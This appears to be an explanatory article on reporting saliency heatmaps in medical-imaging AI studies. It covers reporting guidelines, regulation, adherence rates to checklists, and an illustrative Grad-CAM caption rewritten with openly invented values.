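The word "validated" is a bigger problem because it is ambiguous. For that reason, Tejani and colleagues discourage authors from using "validation" for tests of a model. An author might claim validation after comparing the maps with radiologists' outlines, deleting the highlighted pixels or asking doctors whether they find the maps convincing, but only deletion tests what the network depends on. The guideline's items on statistical uncertainty and robustness apply to the model's performance, not to its maps.

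Collins, Moons and colleagues (2024), in *TRIPOD+AI statement*, list 27 main items to report in studies of models that predict a diagnosis or a future outcome. None of the items deals with explanations or maps, although they point out that with some machine learning models even the predictors used remain unclear. The most useful item for maps is the one on providing the full model, for example as code, because other researchers could then make and test their own. *TRIPOD+AI Expanded Checklist (Explanation & Elaboration Light)* (2024) adds that authors should describe any methods they used to examine the stability of the model, including its individual predictions. Authors could report the stability of the explanations in the same place.

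*The STARD-AI reporting guideline for diagnostic accuracy studies using artificial intelligence* is the newest of the three guidelines. Sounderajah, Guni and colleagues published it in September 2025 after consulting more than 240 people. The STARD-AI (Standards for Reporting of Diagnostic Accuracy-Artificial Intelligence) checklist has 40 items, 18 of them new or modified, and again none is about explanations. Authors must, however, describe the AI test in enough detail for others to replicate it. If radiologists see a heatmap while making the diagnosis, the heatmap is arguably part of the test, so its settings should be described too. Authors must also state whether the system's outputs are stored and open to audit, which could include the maps.

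A study can fully follow TRIPOD+AI or STARD-AI and still publish a heatmap without explaining how the researchers made it. Collins and colleagues describe the TRIPOD+AI items as minimum recommendations, so authors can add these details.

### Regulators and the law

The US Food and Drug Administration's *Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Device Software Functions* is non-binding draft guidance for manufacturers of medical devices that use AI. It includes an example of a model card, a short summary of what a model is for and how well it works. If a device displays heatmaps, its model card would be a sensible place to report their measured error rates.

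The EU's AI Act deals with explanations in more general terms. Article 13 requires high-risk systems to come with instructions that help the organisation using them to interpret their output. Where applicable, the instructions must cover the system's ability to provide information that explains its output. Article 86 gives people who are seriously affected by certain decisions based on a high-risk system's output a right to a clear and meaningful explanation of the system's role and the main elements of the decision. Neither article mentions heatmaps or sets a permitted error rate. A heatmap alone would probably not satisfy Article 86, because it doesn't show what part the system played in the decision.

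The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) has four principles of explainable AI, one of which is that an explanation should correctly reflect how the system reached its output. NIST distinguishes this from whether the output is right. The principles are voluntary and don't specify a test or an acceptable error rate.

### How often do authors comply?

*Adherence to the Checklist for Artificial Intelligence in Medical Imaging (CLAIM)* (2025) combined the results of 15 reviews that had checked 421 studies against the 2020 version of the checklist. The median study reported 68% of the items that applied to it. Fewer than half of the applicable studies met the item on explanation methods and their validation.

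Some of those studies appeared long before the guideline, the earliest in 1997. Reporting of the explanation item improved over the whole period but showed no clear upward trend after 2020. The ratings are also somewhat subjective, and only three of the 28 reviews with several raters measured how well the raters agreed. The analysis counted partly reported items as reported, so the real shortfall may be larger.

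These figures don't show how many authors state a baseline or compare their maps with those of a random network, because a study could meet the item without doing either.

### A caption rewritten

Consider an ordinary caption for a chest X-ray with a red patch:

> Grad-CAM shows that the network focused on the pneumonia in the lower right lung.

The reader learns the name of the method and nothing else about how the researchers made the map. The caption also treats two conclusions as facts, that the network relied on the patch and that the patch shows pneumonia. Here is a better version, in which all the values are invented:

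> This Grad-CAM map for the class "pneumonia" (predicted probability 0.91) comes from the last convolutional layer of a DenseNet-121. Red marks scores above half of the map's maximum. The X-ray was chosen at random from the correctly classified cases. Replacing the red region with healthy tissue lowered the probability to 0.52, a larger drop than for 98 of 99 regions of the same shape placed at random in the lungs (p = 0.02). Maps from 20 copies of the network with random weights were dissimilar to this one (rank correlations from −0.15 to 0.20). In 50 slightly shifted or brightened copies of the X-ray, the red region overlapped with this one by 81% on average after realignment. These results suggest that this network's output depends more on the red region than on most regions of its size, but they do not show that the region is diseased.

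The caption should include the threshold because it determines how much of the lung is coloured red. On a 10 by 10 grid of scores, 12 cells might exceed half the maximum score and 31 might exceed a fifth of it, so the same map could appear to show a small lesion or a large one.

The caption contains two null comparisons because a map could pass either test and fail the other. Comparing the highlighted region with random regions shows whether it has an unusually large effect on the output. Comparing the map with one from a network with random weights shows whether the pattern depends on what the network learned.

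After the replacement, the probability is still slightly above one half, so the network would still report pneumonia if it used that cut-off. The caption therefore can't state that the diagnosis depended on the red region. The experiment also doesn't show whether the rest of the lung mattered, and a different kind of replacement might have had a different effect.

The last two sentences of the caption would have to change if the results were different.

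| Invented result | What the caption could claim |
|---|---|
| 40 of the 99 random regions lower the probability at least as much (p = 0.41) | Grad-CAM's scores are high here, but there is no good evidence that this region matters more than others |
| The random networks give nearly the same map | The map is not evidence of what the network learned |
| The red region moves to the other lung after a slight shift | The result holds only for this exact image |
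| Retrained networks highlight other regions | The result holds for this network but may not hold for others trained on the same task |

If a journal doesn't have room for such a long caption, the correlations and the details of the altered copies could go in a supplement, but the claim and its limits should stay under the picture, where people will read them.

### Burden, box-ticking and p-values

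Producing all this for one figure takes little computing. The invented caption needs 71 maps (the original, 20 from random networks and 50 from altered X-rays) and 100 runs of the network with one region replaced. At a tenth of a second each, that takes about 17 seconds. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* likewise argues that good practice need not require much computing, even for large models, partly because researchers can estimate uncertainty by resampling activations they have already saved. Retraining takes far more computing, but researchers need it only for claims that go beyond the network they are studying.

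People's time is the larger burden, because someone has to decide what a realistic replacement for a piece of lung looks like and check that the software produces it. A hospital that displays thousands of maps can't do this for each one. It could test the method on a representative sample of its own X-rays and show users the resulting error rates. These would describe average performance at that hospital, so a particular map could still be wrong.

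Authors can also claim to follow a checklist without fully doing so. The European Society of Radiology's *Self-reporting with checklists in AI research on medical imaging* found that only 12 of 118 papers that cited CLAIM (10%) supplied a completed checklist, while another 70 (59%) mentioned some adherence without supplying one. When reviewers checked the claims item by item, an average of 19% were invalid, even though these authors had chosen to use the checklist.

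Reporting only that a map passed a randomisation check is nearly worthless, since a map of pure noise can pass one. The check's numerical results are more informative, and code that lets others repeat the check is better still. Reviewers can then find errors the authors missed, such as a comparison with only one random network.

The most serious objection is that a p-value may make a bad map more convincing. A selective test of a highlighted region can give p < 0.001 even for a network with random weights, because it tests the image, not the network. Readers who see "p < 0.001" beside a heatmap will probably take it as evidence of how the network reached its output. A caption with a p-value should state the null hypothesis in words, as the rewritten caption does by describing the random regions.

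Even a p-value for the right question can mislead if the effect is tiny. Suppose that replacing the red region lowers the probability only from 0.91 to 0.90, and that replacing any of the 99 random regions lowers it even less. The p-value would be 0.01, lower than in the rewritten caption, although the region hardly matters to the output. This could happen if the network used evidence spread across both lungs. The size of the fall should always appear next to the p-value so that readers can notice this possibility.
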